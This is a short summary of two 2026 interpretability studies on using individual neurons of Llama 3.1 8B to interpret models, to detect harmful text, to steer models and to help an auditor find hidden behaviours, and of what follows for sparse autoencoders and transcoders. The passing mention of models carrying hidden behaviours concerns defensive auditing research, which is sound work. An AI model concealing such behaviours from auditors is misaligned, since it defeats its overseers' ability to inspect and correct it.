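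Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found more support for using neurons to interpret models by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

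In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried using neurons for safety work. They report that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches based on keywords or similarity. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Sparse autoencoders need a great deal of extra training and neurons need none, so results like these raise the standard that sparse autoencoders have to meet.

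If this work holds up, it most weakens the case for transcoders, because they replace the MLP layers, where the neurons are. An earlier comparison suggested that many transcoder features are essentially individual neurons. The case against dictionaries for the residual stream is weaker, because the residual stream has no neurons of its own.
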